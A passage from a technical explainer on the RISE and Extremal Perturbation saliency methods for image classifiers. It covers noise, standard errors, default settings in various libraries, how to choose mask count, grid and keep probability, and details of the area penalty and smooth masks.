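A classifier scores every class each time it runs, and the masks don't depend on the class being explained, so the same N queries yield a map for every class. To compare "sheep" with "cow" on one photograph, the user weights the same masks once by the sheep scores and once by the cow scores. Facebook's code computes the maps for all classes with one matrix multiplication per batch and selects the requested class at the end. For 1,000 classes and a 224-by-224-pixel image, it stores about 50 million values, or 200 megabytes at four bytes each. A user with little memory can store maps for only the classes of interest.

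Softmax probabilities add up to 1 on every masked image, so the exact RISE values of all the classes add up to 1 at each pixel, and the debiased values add up to 0. Subtracting the "sheep" map from the "cow" map shows which pixels favour "cow" over "sheep", again without new queries.

The same saving applies to object detectors. The vision-explanation-methods code compares the boxes found in each masked image with every box found in the original, so one run produces a map for each original box. A different image needs new queries but can reuse the masks.

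No RISE mask depends on the result of an earlier query, so one computer can process many masked images at once, or several computers can share them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call RISE "embarrassingly parallel" for this reason. The steps of a single Extremal Perturbation search can't run in parallel, because each step of gradient descent starts from the mask that the last step produced. Running RISE in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. RISE needs to keep only a running total for each pixel, so a user can stop early, look at the map and add more masks later.

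### Features that matter together

Some RISE masks hide both goldfish at once, the case that occlusion missed. Random combinations also pick up features that work only in company. In the four-cell example, B does nothing when A is hidden, but half the masks that show B also show A, and B's importance rises above the background as a result. The map gives no hint that B depends on A. A second model with quite different behaviour produces the same map:

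| Visible | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A but not B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B but not A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 |

For both models, RISE gives 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.35, and the debiased maps are also identical. Yet B alone adds nothing to the first model's score and adds 0.2 to the second's. A map has only one number per pixel, so it can't show an interaction between two or more pixels.

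A user who has saved the masks and scores can still look for it by sorting the masks into four groups based on which of two chosen regions are visible, then averaging the scores in each group. This gives a rough version of a table like the one above, because real masks have soft edges. At p = 0.5, each group contains about a quarter of the masks.

The number of informative masks falls quickly as a feature involves more cells. If the score rises only when five particular cells are visible together, one mask in 32 shows them all, or about 250 out of 8,000. With ten cells, one mask in 1,024 does, so the map depends on about eight informative masks.

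### Noisy maps

Petsiuk and colleagues show failures of RISE in the appendix to their paper. In two of them, RISE highlights the more important features but also patches of background. They attribute this partly to sampling, because the average covers only a small subset of the possible masks, and they report that noise is a particular problem when objects vary in size.

Some of the noise comes from dividing by a pixel's expected visibility instead of its actual visibility. Suppose a model always returns 0.5, so the exact map is flat. With 8,000 masks of 0s and 1s and p = 0.5, each pixel is visible in 4,000 masks on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. A pixel visible in 4,045 masks gets a value of 0.506, and one visible in 3,955 gets 0.494. If the colour scale is fitted to the map's range of values, these chance differences appear as red and blue patches throughout the heat map.

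Dividing each pixel's total by the sum of its own mask values, instead of by N × p, reduces the random differences between pixels without extra runs of the model. The map for the model that ignores its input is then exactly flat. In the four-cell example with 100 random masks, the gap between C and D should be zero, and its standard deviation falls from 0.068 to 0.046. The true gap between B and either of them is 0.15. Hatakeyama and colleagues' debiasing formula doesn't reduce the random differences, because it subtracts the same amount from every pixel.

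The remaining noise comes from the other cells. By chance, C may be visible more often than D in masks that also show A and B, and the map then attributes their effect to C. Only more masks or better-chosen ones reduce this noise. It matters most when the map's range is narrow. In Hatakeyama and colleagues' map with values from 0.016 to 0.023, chance could change a pixel's value by about 0.002, more than a quarter of the range, if a few masks scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

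Because the masks are smooth, the noise is smooth too. It forms soft blobs roughly the size of a grid cell, which are easier to mistake for real features than isolated specks. Making a second map with new random masks helps to tell noise from real features, since blobs caused by chance tend to move. Facebook's code fixes the random seed at 0 by default, so the user has to change it to get new masks.

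## Choosing the number of masks, the grid and the keep probability in RISE

A RISE user chooses three settings before the first query: the number of masks N, the size of the grid, and the keep probability p, which is the chance that a grid cell stays visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid, with cells 32 pixels wide, and p = 0.5 throughout. They used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50, and say only that they chose these numbers empirically. They give no rule for adapting the settings to another model or another kind of image.

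### What the libraries use

Software implementations of RISE differ in the settings they use. Facebook's code uses the paper's ResNet50 settings, and Xplique, a library for TensorFlow models, uses the VGG16 ones. Huawei's MindSpore, the explanation library MUPPET and the dataset tool Datumaro each have their own values. The library DIANNA also has its own, although its *Source code for rise_image* cites a notebook by the RISE authors as its basis. xaitk-saliency has no defaults and only suggests example values. MathWorks' *drise* documents MATLAB's version for object detectors, and the MATLAB values below come from one of its worked examples.

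| Software | Masks | Grid | Keep probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8,000 | 7 by 7 | 0.5 | default |
| Xplique | 4,000 | 7 by 7 | 0.5 | default |
| MindSpore | 6,000 | 10 by 10 | 0.5 | fixed in the code |
| DIANNA | 1,000 | 8 by 8 | chosen for each image | default |
| MUPPET | 800 | 7 by 7 | 0.1 | default |
| Datumaro | 100 | 7 by 7 | 0.5 | default |
| xaitk-saliency | 1,000 | 8 by 8 | 0.5 | example |
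| MathWorks | 16,384 | 8 by 8 | 0.85 | example |

One person who reports "RISE with default settings" may have used 100 masks and another 8,000. Anyone who wants to reproduce a published map should explicitly set the number of masks, the grid size and the keep probability.

The meaning of p also needs checking. MUPPET's documentation describes its 0.1 as the probability of setting a mask value to 0, but in MUPPET a 0 leaves the cell unchanged. Each mask therefore shows about 5 of the 49 cells, and each cell is visible in only about 80 of the 800 masks. Looking at a few masked images is the quickest way to find out whether a program uses p as the probability of keeping a cell or of hiding it.

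MindSpore also shifts each mask less than the paper does. The original method shifts by up to a full cell, but MindSpore shifts by at most 10 pixels, and its cells are about 23 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. MindSpore's cell boundaries therefore fall in a limited set of places, and traces of the grid may remain in the map.

### How many masks are enough

The noise in a RISE map follows from the formula. Each mask contributes f × M(λ) / p to the value at pixel λ, where f is the model's score on that masked image, and the RISE value is the average of N such contributions. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is the standard deviation of one contribution divided by √N. For masks made of 0s and 1s, this works out to

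standard error of S(λ) = √( (E[f² | λ visible] / p − S(λ)²) / N )

Cell C of the four-cell example has no effect on the output. When C is visible, the model returns 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 equally often, so the mean of f² is 0.23. Dividing by p = 0.5 gives 0.46. Subtracting the square of C's importance, 0.35² = 0.1225, leaves 0.3375, whose square root is 0.58. The standard error of C's estimated importance is therefore 0.58 / √N, which is 0.058 with 100 masks, 0.018 with 1,000, 0.009 with 4,000 and 0.0065 with 8,000. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. Dividing by each cell's actual visibility instead of by N × p lowers the 0.58 to 0.46, which reduces the error as much as using over 50% more masks.

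How small the error must be depends on the differences the user wants to see. The true gap between B and C is 0.15. With 100 masks, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.066, so B will nearly always rank above C. A gap of 0.01 would require about 41,000 masks to reach three standard errors.

Three standard errors is a better target than two because a map has many cells, and any of them can be too high by chance. If 49 cells had independent errors, at least one would be more than two standard errors above its true value in about two maps out of three, and more than three standard errors above it in about one map in 16.

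As Cooper and colleagues point out, nobody can know ahead of time how many masks will give a faithful map, but a user can measure the noise after a first batch and then add more. For two pixels λ and μ, the user computes f × (M(λ) − M(μ)) / p for every mask, takes the standard deviation of the results and divides it by √N. This gives the standard error of the gap between the two pixels' saliency values. The calculation needs no new queries and also works for soft-edged masks.

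Measurements on real photographs show how quickly the returns diminish. In the master's thesis *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) proposed a variant of RISE and compared it with the original. One of the three experiments used ResNet50 on 200 random ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for the original RISE on the 142 photographs that contain a single object, averaged over eight combinations of grid and keep probability.

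| Masks | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.616 | 75.9% |
| 250 | 0.111 | 0.639 | 83.1% |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.651 | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.661 | 85.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.091 | 0.670 | 86.6% |

Going from 100 masks to 1,000 raised the insertion score by 0.045, and the next 3,000 masks added only 0.009. On the 58 photographs with several objects, the scores were worse at every mask count but levelled off similarly. By these measures, Datumaro's 100 masks are clearly too few, and 1,000 give most of the benefit.

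Averages over many photographs make single maps look steadier than they are. On one photograph, the insertion score typically varied between runs by 0.052 with 100 masks and by 0.017 with 4,000. Using 40 times as many masks cut the variation about threefold, whereas the error at a single pixel should fall about sixfold. The insertion score depends on how the pixels are ranked, and pixels with nearly equal values still change rank between runs.

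Petsiuk and colleagues report a far smaller spread, 0.0006 for the insertion score on ResNet50 over three runs. Sakowicz repeated their setup on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found a spread of 0.016. The most likely reason is that the first figure is the spread of the dataset average and the second is the spread of individual images' scores. Sakowicz also got a lower insertion score, 0.658 against the published 0.727, and could not explain the difference. It is larger than the gain from increasing the number of masks from 100 to 4,000. Comparisons between settings should therefore use scores from the same program, not scores from different papers.

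### What the keep probability changes

The best keep probability p depends on how the model combines parts of the image. Suppose a model returns 1 when four particular cells are all visible and 0 otherwise. If one of those cells is visible, the other three are also visible with probability p³, so the average output is p³; if it is hidden, the output is always 0. The cell's debiased importance is the difference between these two averages, p³.

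Now suppose that any one of the four cells is enough. When a cell is visible, the output is always 1. When it is hidden, the output is 0 only if the other three are hidden as well, so the contrast is (1 − p)³.

The contrast has to be large relative to the noise, which also depends on p. If the user subtracts the average score when a cell is hidden from the average when it is visible, the difference for an irrelevant cell has a standard error of √(Var(f) / (N × p × (1 − p))), where Var(f) is the variance of the score over the masks. The last two columns give the approximate number of masks needed for the contrast to be three times that error.

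| p | Contrast, all four needed | Contrast, any one enough | Masks, all four needed | Masks, any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.729 | 10,000 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 135 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 42 | 10,000 |

No single p suits both models. At p = 0.5, either model needs about three times as many masks as at its better extreme, whereas the wrong extreme requires more than 200 times as many. A p of 0.5 is therefore a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about the model. MUPPET's combination of 800 masks and p = 0.1 is risky because it suits a model that can recognise an object from any small piece, but would probably miss a feature that needs four cells to be visible at once.

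MathWorks' keep probability of 0.85 may suit object detectors because a detected box has to match the target in position as well as class, and a detector probably needs most of the object to be visible to place the box correctly. This is a guess, since MathWorks gives no reason for the value.

Sakowicz recommends setting the keep probability p between 20% and 50%. At high values, relevant and irrelevant cells are nearly always visible together, and the map assigns much of the saliency to the irrelevant ones, an error Sakowicz calls saliency misattribution. Using more masks reduces this error, but only slowly when p is high.

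High values of p also interact with softmax. Sakowicz shows a map for "bull mastiff", made with a high p, in which the dog's eyes and snout are the *least* important region. Those features also raise the scores of other short-faced breeds, such as the pug and the Shih Tzu. When most of the dog is already visible, showing the face raises those scores more than the bull mastiff's. Maps made with a low p did not leave out the face. Both kinds of map can be faithful to the probability, but a high p shows which regions the model relies on when only a little of the picture is hidden, while a low p shows which regions let it recognise the object from a few fragments.

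The evidence for the upper limit of 50% is weak. Sakowicz tried seven values of p from 0.125 to 0.875 on only two photographs, and tried only 0.25 and 0.5 on the 200 photographs. Sakowicz warns in the thesis that the two photographs turned out to be less representative than expected.

The model can also use more of the image than the keep probability p suggests, because masks with soft edges dim many pixels instead of blacking them out. Sakowicz darkened 50 photographs evenly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough for the model to rank the correct class first again in 90% of cases. A pixel with a mask value of 0.4 may therefore be effectively visible to the model.

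### How DIANNA picks p

DIANNA chooses p for the user by trial. Before making a map, it does the following:

1. It takes nine values of p, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.
2. For each value, it draws 100 masks, runs the model on the masked images and computes the standard deviation of every class's score.
3. It keeps the largest of these standard deviations across the classes.
4. It uses the p for which that number is highest.

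The idea is that masks are informative only if they change the model's output. If p is so low that the model recognises nothing, or so high that it recognises everything, the scores barely vary and the map will be mostly noise. The rule works well on the two four-cell models. Apart from chance variation, it would give p = 0.8 when all four cells are needed and p = 0.2 when any one is enough. In both cases, about 52 masks would then give a contrast of three standard errors.

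The search takes 900 queries, nearly as many as the 1,000 used to make the map. It is also flawed because step 3 considers every class. If the user wants a map for "dog" but the score for "cat" varies more, DIANNA tunes p for "cat". Anyone writing their own version should use only the class they want to explain.

A large spread in the scores doesn't guarantee that the masks are informative about the object, because the grey patches themselves can push the score up and down. DIANNA also repeats the search for every image, so two maps in the same study may have different values of p and therefore different background levels. The program prints the selected value, and users can set p themselves to keep it constant.

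### How fine a grid

The grid limits the detail in a map, however many masks the user adds. Suppose the score depends on a single pixel, and ignore the soft edges. Because of the random shift, a second pixel d pixels to its right falls in the same cell with probability 1 − d/c, where c is the cell width. Pixels in the same cell are masked together, while pixels in different cells are masked independently. The second pixel therefore gets 1 − d/c of the first one's debiased importance, although it has no effect on the score. With 32-pixel cells, a pixel 8 pixels away gets 75% and one 16 pixels away gets 50%. The single important pixel becomes a blob about one cell wide at half its peak importance, and soft edges widen it further.

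Cooper and colleagues tested RISE on 256 by 256 arrays with a blurred bright spot in the centre, either 4 or 32 pixels across, using a stand-in model that adds up all the values. They judged the maps from their own method, Hierarchical Perturbation, to be better at both sizes, although RISE used 8,000 masks. A seven-by-seven grid divides these arrays into cells 36 pixels wide, nine times the width of the smaller spot, so more masks would not have made the highlighted area in RISE's map much narrower.

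Cooper and colleagues also show a photograph in which RISE and Extremal Perturbation both failed to locate a fork, while Hierarchical Perturbation, Grad-CAM and one other method that uses the network's internals found it. They suspect that the fork was too small for the region sizes fixed by the first two methods' settings. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by running RISE again with smaller cells, and it explains only one photograph, which they chose because the maps differed so much.

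Smaller cells need more masks. Suppose the score is the fraction of an object that is visible, and the object covers k cells. At p = 0.5, each of those cells has a contrast of 1/k, and an irrelevant cell has a standard error of 1/√(kN), so the contrast reaches three standard errors when N = 9k. An object 128 pixels wide and high covers 16 cells of 32 pixels, which takes 144 masks, or 64 cells of 16 pixels, which takes 576. Halving the cell width therefore quadruples the number of masks. The increase is steeper if the model responds only when a whole feature is visible. If the feature covers 4 cells, one mask in 16 shows all of it, but after the cell width is halved it covers 16 cells, and only one mask in 65,536 shows all of it.

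Consistent with this pattern, Sakowicz's thesis reports that about 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid, but that grids with more than 12 cells to a side give noisy maps unless the user runs more than 10,000 masks. The next table shows RISE's scores on all 200 photographs with 4,000 masks.

| Grid | p | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.25 | 0.112 | 0.630 | 77.3% |
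| 4 by 4 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.628 | 71.3% |
| 5 by 5 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.641 | 83.8% |
| 5 by 5 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.643 | 78.9% |
| 7 by 7 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.648 | 88.7% |
| 7 by 7 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.658 | 85.4% |
| 9 by 9 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.646 | 90.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.661 | 85.9% |

Finer grids did better on almost every measure, but going from 7 to 9 cells helped much less than going from 4 to 7. Finer grids also gave noisier results, and at p = 0.5 the typical spread of the insertion score between runs rose from 0.015 on the coarsest grid to 0.028 on the finest. A p of 0.25 did better than 0.5 on deletion and the pointing game for every grid, but 0.5 did better on insertion for all but the coarsest.

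Xplique's documentation lists the grid size and the number of masks as the most important settings, while Sakowicz concludes from the two-photograph experiment that the keep probability p and the blur of the masks matter most. On the 200 photographs, going from 4 to 9 cells shifted the pointing game score by 13 to 15 percentage points, and changing p shifted it by 3 to 6. The larger sample therefore supports Xplique's view, at least for p between 0.25 and 0.5.

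ImageNet subjects are large, so the table is less reliable as a guide for images with small objects. In validation photographs with a single object, its bounding box covers 49% of the picture on average. In those with five or more objects, each box covers about 8%, or roughly two 32-pixel cells in each direction. For cell nuclei on a microscope slide or distant cars, a grid with 7 cells to a side will often be too coarse, and the user has to either use a finer grid, which needs more masks, or crop the image first.

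### Irregular cells and blank masks

Even with a well-chosen cell size, a cell boundary can cut a feature in two. Sakowicz demonstrates the effect with a photograph of several goldfish and a hand-made mesh that gave each fish its own cell. Adding a boundary through the most important fish lowered its apparent importance below that of another fish, although the photograph and the model had not changed. RISE reduces this effect by shifting the grid randomly for each mask, so that the boundaries fall in different places.

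Sakowicz's variant, Voronoi-RISE, replaces the square cells with irregular polygons. It scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which produces a Voronoi mesh. It then hides some of the polygons, blurs their edges and weights the masks much as RISE does. It draws its masks from many different meshes, whereas RISE shifts a single grid. In the thesis, Sakowicz found that at least 100 meshes are needed to match RISE and recommended 500.

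The polygons help most when cells are large. With 16 cells and p = 0.5, they raised the pointing-game result from 71.3% to 75.9% and lowered the deletion score from 0.126 to 0.109. With the paper's usual settings, on all 50,000 validation images and ResNet50, the deletion score improved from 0.099 to 0.092 and the insertion score from 0.658 to 0.666, but the pointing-game result fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. The polygon masks also take longer to generate, so for most users the gains don't justify switching.

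A side result about blur may be more useful. RISE softens the edges of its cells by enlarging the grid, so larger cells automatically have wider edges. Voronoi-RISE sets the blur separately, and in the two-photograph experiment blur affected map quality far more than cell shape did. Less blur than RISE applies usually gave better maps, but removing the blur entirely made them worse. Edge width is in effect a fourth setting of RISE, which users change without noticing whenever they change the grid. Sakowicz suggests testing RISE with an adjustable blur but did not do so.

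The thesis also deals with masks that hide everything or nothing, which cannot show where the important features are. On a grid of s by s cells, the probability of drawing one is

P(uninformative) = p^(s²) + (1 − p)^(s²)

The probability of a blank mask is practically zero with the paper's settings. With MUPPET's defaults it is about 0.6%, or 5 masks in 800, but for a 3 by 3 grid with p = 0.1 it is about 39%, so more than a third of the queries would be wasted. Sakowicz replaces every blank grid before querying the model, and skips the check when the formula gives a probability below a limit the user sets. On a 4 by 4 grid with p = 0.125, where 12% of masks would be blank, replacing them made the maps converge about 2.5% faster on average.

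Replacing blank masks raises the true keep probability, from 0.1 to about 0.16 in the 3 by 3 case. The ranking of the pixels stays the same, but a user who debiases the map has to use the new value, or part of the background will remain.

### Setting all three on a new dataset

The following procedure combines these results. It applies when the user has already chosen the score and the replacement for hidden pixels, and the model's owner allows a few thousand queries per image.

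1. Pick 20 or so images that cover the range of object sizes in the dataset, and use them only for choosing settings.
2. Decide on the smallest feature the map should separate from its surroundings and make the cells about that wide. If there is no reason to prefer a size, start with 7 cells to a side. Check the formula for uninformative masks if the grid is very coarse or p is far from 0.5.
3. Run 100 masks per image at p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and compare the spread of the scores for the class to be explained. If nearly all the scores are close to zero, p is too low. If nearly all are close to the score of the whole image, it is too high. If the three values do about equally well, keep 0.5.
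4. Make maps with 1,000 masks, save the masks and scores, and compute the standard error of the gap between the highest region and a typical background region. Multiply the number of masks by (3 × standard error / gap)². For example, a gap of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.015 calls for about 5,100 masks.
5. If that number is too high, use larger cells before accepting a noisy map. Doubling the cell width cuts the required masks by a factor of about four in the mild case above, and the loss of detail is at least predictable.
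6. Fix the three values and use them for every image in the study. Someone who adjusts them image by image until the map looks right will end up with maps that match their own expectations, whatever the model is doing.

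## Computing an extremal perturbation and choosing its settings

Extremal Perturbation searches for one good mask instead of averaging many random ones. Two of the same researchers had earlier developed Meaningful Perturbation, whose results depended on weights with no clear meaning, and Extremal Perturbation was designed to address that problem.

### The weighted sum in Meaningful Perturbation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score fall sharply. The search minimises

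λ1 × hidden area + λ2 × roughness + f(m ⊗ x)

Here m ⊗ x is the image with its hidden pixels blurred, and f is the softmax probability of the class. The hidden area is the sum of 1 − m over the cells of the mask. The roughness is the sum of the differences between neighbouring cells, each raised to a power β. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much area and roughness count against a mask. (In the RISE formulas, λ stood for a pixel.)

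With the default β of 3, an abrupt step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise in four steps of 0.25 adds 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06. The term therefore favours gradual edges, which are less likely to trigger artefacts. The search also shifts the image randomly by a few pixels at each step, so a mask can't depend on exact pixel positions.

A smoothness weight doesn't always prevent artefacts. In one example, Fong and Vedaldi used the default weights but filled the hidden area with a constant colour instead of blur. The mask should have removed a pole, but the search left it in place and produced sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky behind it.

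The more basic problem is that a user has no principle for choosing the weights. Fong and colleagues make this criticism in the paper that introduced Extremal Perturbation. The score, the area and the smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. With the default λ1 of 0.0001, for example, hiding a cell is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001, and hiding all 784 cells of the 28 by 28 mask adds a penalty of 0.078.

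According to *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi tuned their 2017 default weights to one network, GoogLeNet. When they applied masks to layers inside another network, VGG-16, they changed λ1 from layer to layer. The last column multiplies the number of cells by λ1.

| VGG-16 layer | Cells in the mask | λ1 | Cost of hiding everything |
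|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 12,544 | 0.00005 | 0.63 |
| pool2 | 3,136 | 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| pool3 | 784 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| pool4 | 169 | 0.005 | 0.85 |
| pool5 | 49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The last column varies about elevenfold, so λ1 does not represent a fixed preference for small regions. For a task that required locating whole objects, they also raised λ1 on the input image to 0.001, ten times the default.

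The same weight can have very different effects on two pictures, even on a single network. The table uses invented numbers to show the best possible score at each area when the user wants a region that keeps the score high. In this example, showing more than 40% of the picture doesn't raise the score further.

| Area shown | Score, picture 1 | Score, picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
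| 10% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A weighted sum subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to a weight times the fraction of the image shown. With a weight of 0.5, the best choice is to show 20% of picture 1 (0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80) and 40% of picture 2 (0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70). Tripling the weight to 1.5 reduces the area for picture 1 to 10% but leaves picture 2 at 40%. No weight selects 10% for picture 2, because showing 40% is better below a weight of 2 and showing nothing is better above it. A user therefore can't find out what the network can do with a tenth of picture 2 by adjusting the weight.

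### Fixing the area instead

Extremal Perturbation takes the area out of the sum and makes it a condition. For an area a, the fraction of the image to keep, the method looks for

m_a = the mask with the highest f(m ⊗ x), among sufficiently smooth masks of area a

The smallest area that reaches the user's threshold is then

a* = the smallest a for which f(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ threshold

The mask at a* is the extremal perturbation. With a threshold of 0.8, a* is 10% for picture 1 and 40% for picture 2. These values can be compared across pictures, and a user can still compute the 10% mask for picture 2.

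In practice, a* can only be one of the areas the user tries. Fong and colleagues try 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A result of 20% therefore means the search found a good enough mask at 20% but not at 10%, and the smallest sufficient region might cover only 11%.

*Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) compares the new masks by eye with those from Meaningful Perturbation (2017). The older masks consistently form one connected region, and some are speckled or miss the object completely, while the new ones can pick out several animals separately. The older masks come from GoogLeNet and the new ones from VGG16, so the networks may account for some of the difference.

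### The steps of the search

TorchRay, Facebook's library of explanation methods, contains the researchers' own program. With the defaults in Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the search on a 224 by 224 pixel image works as follows:

1. Start with a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, all set to 1, so that the whole image is visible.
2. Enlarge the grid into a smooth mask the size of the image.
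3. Blur the image wherever the mask is below 1, and run the model on the result.
4. Subtract a penalty from the score if the mask doesn't have the required area.
5. Use backpropagation to compute how the result would change with each of the 1,024 numbers, and move each number a little in the direction that improves it, keeping it between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the program has completed 800 iterations.

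If the user asks for several areas, the program runs a separate search for each and processes them together as a batch.

### The area penalty

To control the area, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with an ideal list, which has zeros for the hidden fraction and ones for the rest. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. Requiring only that the mask values add up to the right total would allow a mask that shows every pixel at 20% strength when the user wants one that fully shows 20% of the pixels.

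Take ten pixels and a = 0.2. The ideal list has eight zeros and two ones. Suppose the sorted mask values are six zeros, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9:

(0.1 − 0)² + (0.4 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22

If all ten pixels had a value of 0.2, the total would be right, but the penalty would be 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6. The penalty therefore pushes the mask towards zeros and ones as well as towards the right area.

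The penalty doesn't specify which pixels should have the value 1. In the example, it pushes the pixel at 0.4 down and the pixels at 0.8 and 0.9 up. If the pixel at 0.4 helps the model's score enough, it can overtake the one at 0.8, and the penalty then pushes it up instead of down. Sorting doesn't block the gradients, because the program passes each one back to the pixel that supplied the sorted value.

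The code differs from the printed formula in two ways that matter for reproducing the method. First, it averages the squared differences instead of adding them, so the ten-pixel penalty would be 0.022. On a full-size mask, the sum is 67,600 times the average, so applying the paper's weight of 300 to the sum will probably make the penalty so strong that the score hardly influences the mask.

Second, the code measures the area on a mask that extends beyond the image. For a 224-pixel image, this mask is 260 by 260 pixels. Asking for 10% therefore yields about 6,760 visible pixels, which cover 13.5% of the image if they all lie inside it. Users who report areas should measure them on the mask that the program returns.

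The penalty needs its own weight, which seems to bring back the problem of choosing a weight by hand. Fong and colleagues reply that they make the weight as large as they can without causing numerical problems, so the mask meets the area condition almost exactly and the precise weight has little effect on the result. This is mostly convincing, but the weight still has some influence.

A smooth mask has soft edges, so its penalty never reaches zero. According to the supplement, this favours masks with short boundaries. Two equal round patches have about 1.4 times as much edge as one round patch with the same total area, so a heavier penalty weight favours a single compact region. The supplement presents compactness as a benefit, but it is still a preference about shape, and its strength depends on the weight.

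The right starting weight also depends on the scale of the score. At the code's starting weight of 300, a mask with 1% of its values completely wrong loses 3 points. That is modest for the raw scores in the paper's porcupine example, which are plotted on a scale from 0 to 35. A user who substitutes probabilities, which never exceed 1, may need a lower starting weight, because the area penalty would otherwise dominate the search from the first step.

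### Smooth masks and the blur pyramid

The usual way to smooth a mask is to replace each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This weakens small regions. For example, if a cell is 1, its two neighbours are 0 and the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the cell's value drops to 0.5. The search could then never find a mask that fully shows a small detail.

Fong and colleagues take a maximum instead of an average, which they call max-convolution:

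m(u) = the largest value of k(u − v) × g(v), over all cells v

Here u is a pixel, g(v) is the value of grid cell v, and k is the kernel, which equals 1 at the centre and falls with distance. With kernel values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the single cell produces 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the peak stays at 1.

The mask also can't change faster than the kernel does. If cell v sets the mask's value at pixel u, the same cell still contributes its value times the kernel at the new distance to a nearby pixel, and the maximum there can't be lower than that. This limit guarantees a minimum smoothness without a roughness term or a weight λ2.

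With a true maximum, only one cell affects each pixel, so the other cells get no gradient from that pixel. Extremal Perturbation therefore uses a smooth maximum, a weighted average in which a value y has weight exp(y / T), with 1/T set to about 20. For the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the smooth maximum is 0.89, close to the true maximum, but the cell that produced the 0.8 also gets some gradient. A very large T would give the plain average, 0.6. The smoothness proof is for the true maximum, so it holds only approximately for the smooth maximum.

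The kernel formula appears to contain a misprint. Both the preprint and the conference paper by Fong and colleagues give it as

k(z) = exp(max{0, z − 1}² / 4)

At z = 3 this is 2.7, so a cell would have more effect on distant pixels than on its own, and mask values could exceed 1. The text says that the kernel is flat in the centre and then decays, which requires a minus sign in front of the square. The code has one:

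k(z) = exp(−2 × max{0, z − 0.5}²)

The constants also differ, mostly because the units do. The code measures distance in multiples of 21 pixels, or three grid cells. The paper applies its kernel before enlarging the grid, so its distance probably counts cells. If d is the distance in cells, the code's kernel is exp(−(2/9) × max{0, d − 1.5}²) and the corrected formula is exp(−(1/4) × max{0, d − 1}²). The code's kernel is somewhat wider. Three cells from the centre, its value is 0.61, while the corrected formula gives 0.37.

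The kernel width limits how small a region the mask can show. With the default settings, a single cell at full strength produces a patch about 46 pixels across at half its peak value, which covers about 3% of a 224-pixel image. This fits Cooper and colleagues' suspicion that Extremal Perturbation missed the fork because the fork was too small for the method's settings.

The program computes the blur pyramid, the stack of blurred copies described earlier, before the search begins, because computing a new blur at every iteration would be slow. The default pyramid has eight copies, with blur widths in equal steps from 20 pixels down to 0. A mask value of 0.5 falls halfway between the fourth and fifth copies, whose widths are 11.4 and 8.6 pixels, so the program averages the two.

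### Preserve, delete or both

The search so far looks for a region that keeps the score high on its own. Fong and colleagues call this the preservation game, and they also offer a deletion game and a hybrid:

- preservation: make f(m ⊗ x) as high as possible
- deletion: make f((1 − m) ⊗ x), the score of everything outside the region, as low as possible
- hybrid: make f(m ⊗ x) − f((1 − m) ⊗ x) as high as possible

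The earlier goldfish example shows how they differ. Parts A and B each contain a fish, C contains only water, and the score is 1 if at least one fish is visible.

| Region | Score of the region | Score of the rest | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At an area of one part, preservation selects either fish, while deletion doesn't distinguish fish from water, because hiding any single part leaves a fish in view. At an area of two parts, deletion and the hybrid both select the two fish, while preservation may select one fish and one part of water. Only the hybrid gives a sensible result at both areas.

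Fong and Vedaldi preferred deletion in 2017. They argued that a mask can always remove some evidence for the class from an image. But if the original score is already low, a preservation mask may be able to raise it only by introducing artefacts. They also found that a few preservation masks were unstable. The 2019 paper still uses preservation for most of its results, and the code does so by default.

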